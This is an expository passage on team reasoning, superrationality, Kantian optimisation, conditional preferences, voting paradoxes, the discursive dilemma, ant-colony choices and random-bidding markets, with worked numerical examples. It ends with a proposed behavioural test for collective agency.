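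Suppose Row thinks Column will choose High with probability p. High is then worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better if p is above 1/3. Row needs a reason to believe that it is. Knowing that Column is rational doesn't help, because a rational Column will choose High only if she has a reason to think that Row will. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle.

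Row cannot justify choosing High by setting p at 1/2 on the grounds that he knows nothing about Column's choice. This assumption leads him to the right answer, since it makes High worth 1 and Low only 1/2. But Column can work this out too, and she would then choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that p is 1/2.

Caring about the other player doesn't help either. The two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so if each gives the other's payoff *a* times the weight of their own, every number in the table is multiplied by 1 + *a* and both equilibria remain. The fully altruistic harvesters had the same trouble settling on one split of 6.

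### The steps of team reasoning

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write team reasoning out as an argument. In slightly simplified form, each player reasons as follows:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants U, a measure of how well the group does, to be as high as possible.
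4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions makes U higher than any other combination does.
5. Therefore I should do my part in that combination.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Someone identifies with a group if they think of it as a single agent with a single objective. If the group has only one member, the argument describes ordinary individual choice, so Gold and Sugden can present the standard model as a special case.

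In Hi-Lo, U is the payoff that both players get. It is highest when both choose High, so each chooses High without first estimating p.

The same argument applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, the two players together get 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so each should cooperate if U is this total. Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money.

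Binmore has called this sort of conclusion "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Since the payoffs are utilities, he argues, a player who cooperates must have been playing a different game. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what each player wants when acting as an individual. A player who sees the game as a problem for the pair is pursuing the pair's objective, which needn't match either player's own payoffs. The reply is coherent, but it gives up the idea that a person's utility function represents whatever they choose, so anyone who defines utility by choice will side with Binmore.

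Team reasoning works less well for the harvesters. If U is their total earnings, it is highest whenever they take 6 between them, however they split it. No single combination is best, so the fourth premise is false and the argument doesn't reach a conclusion. If U is instead the lower of the two harvesters' earnings, 3 each is the only best combination. So "What should we do?" has a definite answer only once the pair has settled what counts as doing well. Adding up payoffs also requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Hi-Lo avoids both difficulties because one outcome is better for everyone than any other.

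### When the partner may not reason this way

The second premise is demanding, since people often can't tell whether a stranger sees a situation as a shared problem. The economist Michael Bacharach compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Someone who notices that both players gain from mutual cooperation may see a problem "for us", while someone who notices the chance of a double-cross sees a problem "for me". Bacharach let ω stand for the probability that any given player sees the problem as one "for us".

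A team reasoner then looks for the best plan for the pair, knowing that each player will follow it only with probability ω and will otherwise defect. Gold and Sugden use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 6 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. If U is the average payoff, these outcomes are worth 8, 6 and 5 to the pair. A plan to cooperate has an expected value of

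8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

A plan to defect is worth 6, and a plan to cooperate is worth more when ω is above 1/2. For example, cooperating is worth 6.24 at ω = 0.6 but only 5.84 at ω = 0.4.

In the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone cooperator still raises the pair's total from 2 to 5. Bacharach's team reasoner therefore cooperates even when she is certain that her partner will defect. Similarly, in the harvesting game, if U is total earnings, a team reasoner whose partner is sure to take 4 takes 2 to keep the total harvest at 6. She earns 12 and her partner earns 24, although she could have earned 16 by taking 4.

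This didn't trouble Bacharach, because the player is doing what is best for the pair, but it troubles Robert Sugden, who developed the theory independently. Sugden holds that people reason as a team to benefit each member, and only when they have some assurance that the others will do the same. He asks what agreement it would be rational for each person to make if they were all sure that everyone would keep it. In his later work, an arrangement counts as benefiting each member if it gives each person more than they could guarantee themselves alone.

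That protects people from exploitation, but the standard is low. No single choice in Hi-Lo guarantees a player anything, so both choosing Low meets the standard, as does both choosing High. In the harvesting game, a partner who took 12 would make the catch worthless, so a harvester can guarantee itself only 0, and taking 4 each meets the standard, as does taking 3 each. Bacharach's theory explains why people choose High but leaves team reasoners open to exploitation, while Sugden's later theory protects them but doesn't explain why people choose High.

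Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks that rationality requires anyone to join a team. Bacharach regarded identifying with a group as a psychological event, and Sugden regards it as a choice that instrumental rationality can't assess. The philosopher Susan Hurley gave rationality a larger role. She argued that a person can see that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve by acting as an individual.

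Gold and Colman doubt that this shows it is rational to identify with a group. It relies on judging the group from the individual's point of view, and one could equally judge the individual from the group's. They draw an analogy with a person over time, whom economists sometimes model as a series of momentary selves with different preferences. The momentary self makes each choice, but few people think its preferences should override those of the whole person. Similarly, individuals make the choices in a group, but that doesn't settle whose goals should count. Gold and Colman conclude that the case for identifying with a group probably has to be moral. Team reasoning can therefore explain why a group member should cooperate, but it can't show that a determined individualist has made a mistake in reasoning.

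### Rival explanations, and experiments that try to separate them

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed adding a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but only by assuming it, and they regarded the rule as a stopgap. Harsanyi later dropped it because of an argument by Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or go after hares separately.

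| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Aumann concluded that if the hunters talk beforehand and agree on the stag, their messages carry no information about what they will do. Each wants the other to hunt stag whatever they plan to do themselves. If the other hunts stag instead of hare, a stag hunter's payoff rises from 0 to 9 and a hare hunter's from 7 to 8. A hunter who plans to hunt hare therefore has as much reason to say "stag" as one who plans to hunt stag.

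Another explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a level-0 player chooses at random or by some simple cue, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1. Against a random partner, the expected payoff is 1 for High and 1/2 for Low, so a level-1 player chooses High, and so do players at every higher level. Gold and Colman object that these players hold false beliefs about their partners and so aren't fully rational. Their objection counts against the theory as a standard of rationality, but real players may well hold false beliefs.

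The Stag Hunt separates the two explanations better than Hi-Lo does. Against a random partner, hunting stag is worth 4.5 on average and hunting hare is worth 7.5. A level-1 player therefore hunts hare, and so do players at every higher level, while two players who know that they are both team reasoners hunt stag. However, a third theory, strong Stackelberg reasoning, also predicts that players hunt stag. In this theory, players choose as though their partner will foresee their choice and make the best reply to it, so they expect 9 from hunting stag and 7 from hunting hare.

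Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments to try to distinguish team reasoning from limited-depth reasoning. Some people picked an item from a set, others guessed what the pickers had picked, and others tried to choose the same item as a partner. If people coordinate by thinking a step or two beyond a gut choice, those trying to match should favour the same items as the pickers and guessers. One experiment supported this account and the other supported team reasoning. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

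Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose (2008) used everyday stories and abstract games, each with only one Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for the group. Most players chose the option that follows from team reasoning. This is good evidence against the view that people always make selfish best replies. It is weaker evidence for team reasoning in particular, because someone who merely cared about the other players' payoffs might choose the same way.

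Colman (2022), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, writes that team reasoning has done better than its competitors in rigorous tests. His earlier article with Gold is more cautious. It cites evidence for several of the theories and reports that the most common depth of reasoning in experiments is level 1, followed by level 2. The caution seems right, since different people may use different methods and one person may switch between them.

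People can also coordinate without reasoning about what to do. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (Lerique, 2022) discusses an experiment in which two people each move an invisible marker along a line and feel a vibration when it touches something. Each has to click on the other's marker and ignore a decoy that copies its movements. Neither can tell the two apart, and each is about as likely to click after touching the decoy as after touching the marker. But they click on the marker more often overall, because when the two markers meet, both people feel it and turn back, so the markers keep meeting.

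### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter reached cooperation by another route in the early 1980s. He argued that perfectly rational players of a symmetrical game should take account of the fact that they will all reason alike, and he called such players superrational. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, his argument has five premises:

1. The players face identical payoffs and have the same information.
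2. The problem has one rational answer, and each player is rational enough to find it.
3. Each player knows this about the other, so each knows that they will make the same choice.
4. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
5. Each player prefers mutual cooperation.

So each should cooperate. In the harvesting game, the same argument leads each harvester to consider only equal harvests, and the best of these is 3 each.

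Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so even a group of thoughtful people didn't behave as if the problem had one obvious answer. Each defector earned 6 × 5 + 13 × 1 = $43, and each cooperator earned 5 × 3 = $15. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

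Critics mostly attack the step from the premises to the conclusion. A defender of the standard model can agree that two rational players will choose alike but conclude that both will defect. My choice doesn't cause yours, so I still do better by defecting, whatever you do. Gold and Colman make this objection to a related theory, social projection, which holds that people expect others to choose as they do. A player who leans towards defecting may infer that a similar partner probably leans the same way, but cooperating wouldn't change what the partner does. Most decision theorists accept the objection, although the debate continues.

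Superrationality is harder to dismiss when the players are two copies of one program. Neither copy causes the other's output, but whoever writes the program determines both. The programmer can therefore choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and has an ordinary causal reason to choose cooperation. Hofstadter argues that each player should reason as if they were choosing for both, as the programmer does, but two separate people each control only their own choice.

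Hi-Lo doesn't raise this problem. Once the players know that they will choose alike, both prefer High, and neither could gain by switching alone.

### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer keeps individual agents and their payoffs but changes the comparison they make. An agent looking for a Nash equilibrium asks whether it would gain if it alone changed its harvest, while Roemer's Kantian optimiser asks whether it would gain if all the agents changed their harvests in the same way. The name comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow.

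In the main version, the common change multiplies both harvests by a factor r. The first harvester then earns rx(12 − r(x + y)). It wants no change only if this is highest at r = 1, which requires 12 − 2(x + y) = 0, or x + y = 6. The second harvester's condition is the same. If the harvests are equal, each takes 3.

For example, suppose the harvesters start at the Nash equilibrium, where each takes 4 and earns 16. If both harvests were scaled by a factor r, each harvester would earn 4r(12 − 8r), which is highest at r = 3/4. Both would therefore like both harvests cut by a quarter, to 3 each, which raises their earnings to 18 each. Neither would then want to scale both harvests up or down again.

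The rescaling test allows unequal splits. If one harvester takes 2 and the other takes 4, they earn 12 and 24, and neither wants to rescale, because doubling or halving both harvests keeps the ratio between them. In another version of Roemer's idea, the agents ask whether they would like everyone to add or subtract the same amount. This requires 3x + y = 12 and x + 3y = 12, so each must take 3. At 2 and 4, the first harvester would like both to take more, and the second would like both to take less. The answer therefore depends on whether changing "in the same way" means multiplying by the same factor or adding the same amount.

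A harvester whose partner takes 3 can still earn 20.25 by taking 4.5, as someone who objected to superrationality will point out. This is consistent with Roemer's theory, because a Kantian optimiser doesn't believe that its partner will copy it. It uses the common change as a test of what to do, which makes sense mainly among people who trust each other to use the same test. The theory therefore avoids the mistake about causation, but people must have some other reason to adopt the test.

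### Preferences that depend on other people's preferences

So far, each agent's own ranking has stayed the same whatever the others wanted. Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, let one agent's ranking depend on another's. In their example, a manager and an employee each choose between two actions, which gives four joint outcomes. The manager ranks these unconditionally. The employee forms four rankings, one for each outcome that the manager might most want, without needing to know which outcome that is.

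A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the rankings combine. The manager decides whether to launch a product now or wait, and weights these options 0.6 and 0.4. The employee decides whether to work late. If the manager favours launching, the employee gives working late a weight of 0.9 and normal hours 0.1. If she favours waiting, he gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Stirling and Felin combine such weights using the chain rule from probability theory, in which the probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, but here the weights are strengths of preference rather than probabilities.

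| | Works late | Works normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch now** | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| **Wait** | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

The pair as a whole favours launching now with the employee working late. Adding up each column gives the employee's own weights after the manager's influence, which are 0.62 for working late and 0.38 for normal hours.

Stirling and Felin prove that this way of combining preferences is right exactly when three conditions hold. Influence must not be circular, and strengthening an individual preference must never weaken the joint one. The third condition, framing invariance, is more demanding. It must be possible, at least in principle, to reach the same table by starting from the employee's preferences and letting the manager's depend on them.

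In the example, this means starting from the employee's weights, 0.62 for working late and 0.38 for normal hours. To recover the table, the manager must give launching a weight of 0.54/0.62 = 0.87 if the employee favours working late, and 0.06/0.38 = 0.16 if the employee favours normal hours. So the theory allows the employee to defer to the manager only if the manager would also be strongly swayed by the employee. A manager who gave launching a weight of 0.6 whatever the employee wanted would violate the condition.

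Stirling and Felin acknowledge that framing invariance fails when a manager is intransigent. They reply that it is still a weaker assumption than the standard one, that nobody's preferences depend on anybody else's, because framing invariance holds automatically whenever the standard assumption does. But the theory excludes one-way influence, which is common in organisations.

Stirling and Felin apply the theory to a small ultimatum game, in which the proposer can make only a high or a low offer. An intemperance index measures the proposer's greed, and an indignation index measures how readily the responder takes offence. The simplest way to combine the two players' preferences is to multiply their weights. For example, if the proposer gives a low offer a weight of 0.6 and a high one 0.4, and the responder gives rejecting a low offer 0.5 and rejecting a high one 0, the pair's weights are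 0.3 for a low offer accepted, 0.3 for a low offer rejected and 0.4 for a high offer accepted. The pair's preferred outcome is then an accepted high offer, although the proposer alone favours a low one. Stirling and Felin likewise find that group and individual preferences agree for some values of the indices and conflict for others.

If we raise the two weights to 0.8 and 0.9, the pair's favourite outcome is a rejected low offer, which has a weight of 0.72 and leaves both players with no money. This is less strange if the number measures how well the players' attitudes fit together, which is close to how Stirling and Felin interpret it. But the number is then a poor guide to what would be good for the pair. Like the indices in Stirling's Prisoner's Dilemma, the two weights apply to only one game.

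Lerique reports that both this theory and team reasoning can solve Hi-Lo. Suppose Row gives High a weight of 2/3 and Column wants whatever Row wants. Both choosing High then has a weight of 2/3, and both choosing Low has a weight of 1/3. But this assumes that Row prefers High outright, when his difficulty was that he had a reason to choose it only if Column would. Lerique also discusses Andre Hofmeyr and Don Ross's claim that conditional preferences are the more general tool because they can represent groups whose members have conflicting interests. This seems right as a point about modelling, but the ability to represent almost any influence between players doesn't explain why players of Hi-Lo end up influencing each other in this particular way.

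### Is this ordinary maximisation with social preferences?

Not all these theories describe people who maximise utility and happen to care about others, though a sceptic may say they do. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo et al., 2024) reviews the main models of such social preferences, in which some people may want everyone's payoffs to be high and others may dislike inequality. These models change only the agent's utilities, while the other proposals change different parts of the standard model.

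| Proposal | What it changes | Result in the harvesting game |
|---|---|---|
| **Social preferences** | Utilities | Often several equilibria |
| **Team reasoning** | The unit of agency, and with it the utilities | 3 each, if the pair values equality |
| **Superrationality** | The rule of reasoning | 3 each |
| **Kantian optimisation** | The rule of reasoning | A total of 6, or 3 each in the additive version |
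| **Conditional preferences** | How utilities form, with an added ranking for the group | Depends on who influences whom |

Changing players' utilities can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium without ruling out mutual defection, as Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion shows. With two players, the one who earns less subtracts α times the gap from their own payoff, and the one who earns more subtracts β times the gap. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. But cooperating against a defector is worth 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5, which is less than the 1 from defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, and the game has become a Stag Hunt.

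Similarly, with the same values of α and β, any equal harvest from 3 to 4.5 is an equilibrium for the harvesters. Each is willing to match the other at 3, but also at 4. Social preferences make cooperation possible, but they don't give the harvesters a reason to expect it.

*Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* (Duijf 2021) proves that this is a general limitation. In Hi-Lo, no model based on dislike of inequality can rule out both players choosing Low, because their payoffs are always equal. Models that weight a player's own payoff and the other's fail too. So does Matthew Rabin's model, in which people reward kindness and punish unkindness, because if both choose Low, each is being as kind as possible given what the other is doing.

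But Duijf also finds a utility function that works. He supposes that people care about the group actions they take part in, and gives each person a utility of

γ × own payoff + δ × the best group result that their own action allows.

If both players of Hi-Lo choose Low, each has a utility of γ + δ. A player who switches to High gets no payoff, but has a utility of 2δ from doing their part in the best group result. If δ is larger than γ, switching increases the player's utility, and both choosing High is the only equilibrium. Duijf concludes that team reasoning can be viewed as a change of utilities after all.

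Colman replies that one can imitate any theory in this way, by giving every player a utility of 1 if everyone makes the choices the theory predicts and 0 otherwise. His claim that this leaves both choosing High as the only equilibrium in Hi-Lo isn't quite right. Both choosing Low remains a weak equilibrium, because a player who switches alone to High still gets 0. This is easily fixed by giving each player 1 for making the predicted choice, whatever the others do, so that nobody has a reason to do anything else. Since the trick works for every theory, it can't show that any of them is really about utilities.

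Colman adds that if the payoffs in Hi-Lo are already utilities, there is nothing left to transform. He also points out that Duijf's second term contains the quantity that a team reasoner maximises. These are good objections to the claim that team reasoning is just a social preference. Duijf's formula is still useful, because it applies the same two weights to many games and yields its own predictions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the total payoff as the group's result, a player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator only if 3γ + 6δ is more than 5γ + 5δ, that is, if δ is more than twice γ. Someone whose δ is 1.5 times γ would therefore choose High in Hi-Lo but defect against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Bacharach's theory, by contrast, a person who has taken the group's point of view gives no separate weight to their own payoff.

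The sceptic is therefore right that observed choices in a single game can't show that people reason as a team, since some utility function will always fit those choices. The changes of wording that Capraro and colleagues review are more revealing, because they leave every payoff the same. In one experiment, people cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it was called the "community game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". Bacharach could say that the word "community" leads more people to see a problem "for us". But a defender of social preferences could reply that, if dislike of inequality has turned the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, the name may only change what people expect their partners to do.

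That explanation doesn't work for the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other makes no choice that the first could form expectations about. Capraro and colleagues report that people gave less when the instructions called giving "boosting" than when they called it "donating". Utilities that depend only on who gets how much can't account for this difference. Team reasoning doesn't obviously account for it either, since neither word refers to a group. People seem to care about the kind of act they perform as well as its results, which is closer to Sen's commitment than to any theory of joint reasoning.

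## When a group is itself a rational agent

A team reasoner does her part in whatever is best for her group, so she needs to know what that is. In Hi-Lo this is easy, because both players gain from the same outcome. Courts, companies and countries have members who disagree, but people still say that a court believes something or a country wants something. If such statements are literally true, the group's preferences and judgments should be about as consistent as a sensible person's.

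### Condorcet's voting cycle

One way to find out what a group prefers is to let its members vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting can give an inconsistent result even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people own a fishery and must choose a small, medium or large catch for the year.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eva** | Small | Medium | Large |
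| **Finn** | Medium | Large | Small |
| **Gita** | Large | Small | Medium |

One majority prefers small to medium (Eva and Gita), another prefers medium to large (Eva and Finn), and a third prefers large to small (Finn and Gita). The group's preferences are therefore intransitive, even though each owner's are transitive. Like the stamp collector, the group could pay for one change after another and end up where it started, with a majority in favour of every payment.

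The owners could instead vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, but the result would depend on the order, so whoever sets the order can get any of the three. If the owners start with small against medium, small wins and then loses to large. If they start with medium against large, the final winner is small, and if they start with large against small, it is medium.

The cycle depends on Gita, who likes a large catch best and a medium one least. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If Gita ranked medium second, medium would beat both small and large.

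### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better voting rule would avoid the problem for all voters, including those like Gita. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do so without giving up something else that seems reasonable. His theorem applies to rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. If the group has at least two members, and only finitely many, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

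1. Unrestricted domain: the group's ranking is complete and transitive, whatever rankings the members have.
2. The Pareto condition: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others prefer.

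Majority voting fails the first condition, as the fishery shows. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, always produces a transitive ranking but fails the third. Suppose three voters rank small, medium, large and two rank medium, large, small. Small gets 6 points and medium gets 7, so the group prefers medium. If the two voters then switch their second and third choices, small gets 8 points and medium still gets 7, so the group prefers small. No voter has changed their preference between small and medium. The result changed because two voters moved large, which all five rank below medium, from second place to third.

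Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule uses only the members' rankings. If the owners could measure on a common scale how much each of them would gain from each catch, they could rank the options by total gain. But in the standard model, utilities can't be compared between people, so there is no such scale.

James Buchanan, another economist, replied in 1954 that only individuals have preferences, so nobody should expect a vote to produce a consistent ranking. He even saw some merit in cycles, because they prevent a fixed majority from getting its way every time. This is a good answer if voting only settles disputes, but it is less satisfying if the group has to carry out a plan over several years. For example, a fishery would have trouble deciding how many boats to buy if it changed its catch whenever an owner called another vote.

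### The discursive dilemma

Some groups also need consistent judgments. A court, for example, has to give reasons for its verdicts. In the 1980s and 1990s, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a problem with this. The philosopher Philip Pettit later generalised it and called it the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a woman owes damages, which she does if and only if she had a valid contract and broke it.

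| | Was the contract valid? | Did she break it? | Must she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's three answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. By majority vote, the court finds that the contract was valid and that she broke it, but also that she doesn't have to pay.

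The court could vote only on the verdict. The woman would then not have to pay, but the court would have no coherent set of reasons for its decision. Or it could vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from them, in which case she must pay although two of the three judges think she shouldn't. Voting on the premises also gives the judges a reason to misreport their views. If Judge B cares mainly about the verdict, he can say that the contract was invalid, and she will not have to pay.

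Christian List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that work for any combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition. For connected questions like those in the contract case, no such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

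If a court accepted a proposition only when more than two thirds of its judges did, it would never contradict itself on these three questions. But in this case it couldn't answer any of them, and a court has to reach a verdict.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that a coherent group must sometimes depart from its members' majority view. If the court is to answer all three questions consistently, the three judges have to overrule a majority on validity, on the breach or on payment. A group is under more pressure to do this when it decides the questions at different times. Suppose the court rules in January that contracts of this kind are valid, and in March that the woman broke hers. In June it has to decide whether she must pay. Most of its judges think she need not, but its earlier rulings imply that she must. If the court follows those rulings, we can't work out its view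 on payment from what most of its judges think about payment. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right.

An individualist can accept the mathematics and still resist the conclusion. The court's view depends entirely on what the three judges think and on the procedure they follow. List and Pettit agree, although they add that the court's view on one question may depend on the judges' views on others. The individualist can also explain why the judges follow the procedure, since each may want the court to be respected or fear criticism for ignoring precedent. Binmore would probably call the practice an equilibrium, like driving on the left. On this account, "the court believes she must pay" is a convenient summary of how three people have agreed to behave.

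The individualist seems right that a court consists of nothing more than its judges and their procedure. But a lawyer predicting the June verdict will do better to read the court's record than to ask the judges whether they personally think the woman should pay. A lawyer who knew every judge's views and motives would not need to attribute beliefs to the court, but few lawyers know that much. So the case for group agents is stronger as a claim about explanation and prediction than as a claim about what exists.

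### Ant colonies

Condorcet and Pettit show how consistent individuals can form an inconsistent group, but experiments on ants have found that inconsistent individuals can form a consistent one. Acorn ants live in colonies of 50 to 200. When their nest is damaged, scouts look for a new one. A scout that accepts a site leads other ants there one at a time, and once enough ants have gathered, they start carrying the rest of the colony over.

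In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested whether a colony's choice between two nests changes when a worse third nest is available. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the researchers offered 26 colonies a choice between two artificial nests. Nest A had a dark interior, which suggests thick walls, but its large entrance was hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The colonies split about equally between the two.

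The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter. Honeybees and hummingbirds choosing between two equally good sources of nectar can start to prefer one of them when a worse third source is added, and people make similar mistakes. The decoys had no effect on the ant colonies' choices, whereas adding an irrelevant alternative can change the result of a Borda count.

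Single ants might also ignore decoys, so this result doesn't show that being in a group helped. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested this in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* by giving isolated ants and whole colonies the same choice. The isolated ants changed which of the two nests they preferred after experiencing an unattractive decoy, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same.

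The likely explanation is that an ant in a colony usually visits only one nest and so has nothing to compare it with. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model that reproduces the choices colonies make. In it, each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. Suppose 60 scouts divide evenly between A and B, and 60 per cent of them accept the nest they find. Each nest then has 18 recruiters. If a decoy draws away a third of the scouts, and all of these reject it, A and B still have equal numbers of recruiters, now 12 each, because no scout rates B more highly after seeing the decoy.

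This differs from the best-known reason for trusting groups, which also goes back to Condorcet. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. But if each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time. Voting filters out scattered mistakes but amplifies those that most voters share. A decoy pushes everyone who compares the options in the same direction, so a vote among ants that had each visited all three nests wouldn't have solved the problem. The colony avoids the mistake because its ants don't make the comparison that causes it.

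Colonies also seem to use their time better than lone ants. When two nests are similar, choosing the worse one does little harm, so long deliberation is mostly wasted. In *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, lone ants took longer to move when the two nests were similar, while colonies decided faster. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, report that colonies also suffer less from choice overload, in which decisions get worse as options increase.

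But groups don't always do better than individuals. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies had no advantage when the task was easy. Individuals even did better than colonies on the easy task, according to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*.

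Groups don't always resist decoys either. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled groups in which an option attracts more support the more it already has. They found that the strength of this feedback determines how often the group picks the best option, and that the ideal strength depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback suits a choice among four options may therefore choose badly between two. Slime moulds, which explore by growing tubes towards food, have strong feedback, and their preferences change when researchers add options. Ants recruit each other one at a time, which gives much weaker feedback, and Nicolis and colleagues think this explains why ants' preferences are more stable.

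Nicolis and colleagues conclude that calling a group rational or irrational is less informative than asking why it uses feedback of a certain strength. That seems right about the mechanism, but an ant colony that moves into the worse nest still suffers for it. The ants also have an easier problem than the fishery owners, because they all need much the same thing from a nest, even though they have seen different things.

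### Markets of traders who bid at random

Buyers and sellers want opposite things, so a market is a harder test of whether a group can do well without clever members. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random. In their auction, buyers could bid and sellers could make offers at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met an offer. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller a private cost.

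Gode and Sunder compared human traders, most of them business students, with two kinds of program in five markets. One kind chose any price between 1 and 200 with equal probability. The other also chose at random but couldn't make a loss, so a buyer never bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the highest total profit possible.

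| Traders | Average efficiency in the five markets |
|---|---|
| **Random, losses allowed** | From 49% to 90% |
| **Random, no losses** | From 97% to 99.9% |
| **People** | From 90% to 100% |

The programs that couldn't make a loss had no memory, didn't learn and didn't try to make a profit, but their markets were about as efficient as the human ones.

A smaller market shows how this can happen. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The total gain is largest, at 8, when only the buyer who values the unit at 10 and the seller whose cost is 2 trade. If the other two also trade, the total gain falls by 2, because that buyer values the unit at 6 and that seller's cost is 8. The rule against losses prevents this second trade.

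The market can also fall short of the maximum gain if the buyer who values the unit at 6 buys from the cheaper seller. That trade gains only 4, and even if the other two then trade for a gain of 2, the total is 6, or 75 per cent of the maximum. The auction makes this less likely because the highest bid wins. If each buyer bids at random, with every amount from 0 to their value equally likely, the buyer who values the unit at 10 bids higher 70 per cent of the time.

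Gode and Sunder also found that prices tended to approach the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, argued that this result depended on the structure of the markets. They showed, by calculation and simulation, that random traders' average price comes close to the equilibrium price only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical.

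For example, suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each want one unit and value it at 150. Sellers competing for a sale would undercut each other until the price was close to 50. Random sellers never ask for less than 50 but often ask for much more, so the average price stays well above 50. However, each trade creates a total gain of 100, whatever the price and whoever makes it, so the market is fully efficient once all five buyers have bought. Random trading can therefore produce the maximum total gain and still give the buyers much less of it than competition would.

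Cliff and Bruten's own programs adjusted their target profit after seeing the prices at which others bid and traded. This small amount of learning was enough to bring prices close to equilibrium in markets where random traders failed to do so. So the rules of a market can produce some of the results that economists usually credit to rational traders, but how much depends on the market and on whether we look at total gains or prices. Even the random traders were individually rational in one respect, since they never accepted a loss.

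### A behavioural test for collective agency

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model that treats it as one rational, goal-directed agent successfully predicts its behaviour. This test applies to any kind of group and requires no knowledge of its members' thoughts. Their main concern is that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. They also mention markets, schools of fish and jazz bands as groups that it may be natural to treat as one agent, though a market that allocates goods well isn't obviously an agent, since its goals are hard to identify.

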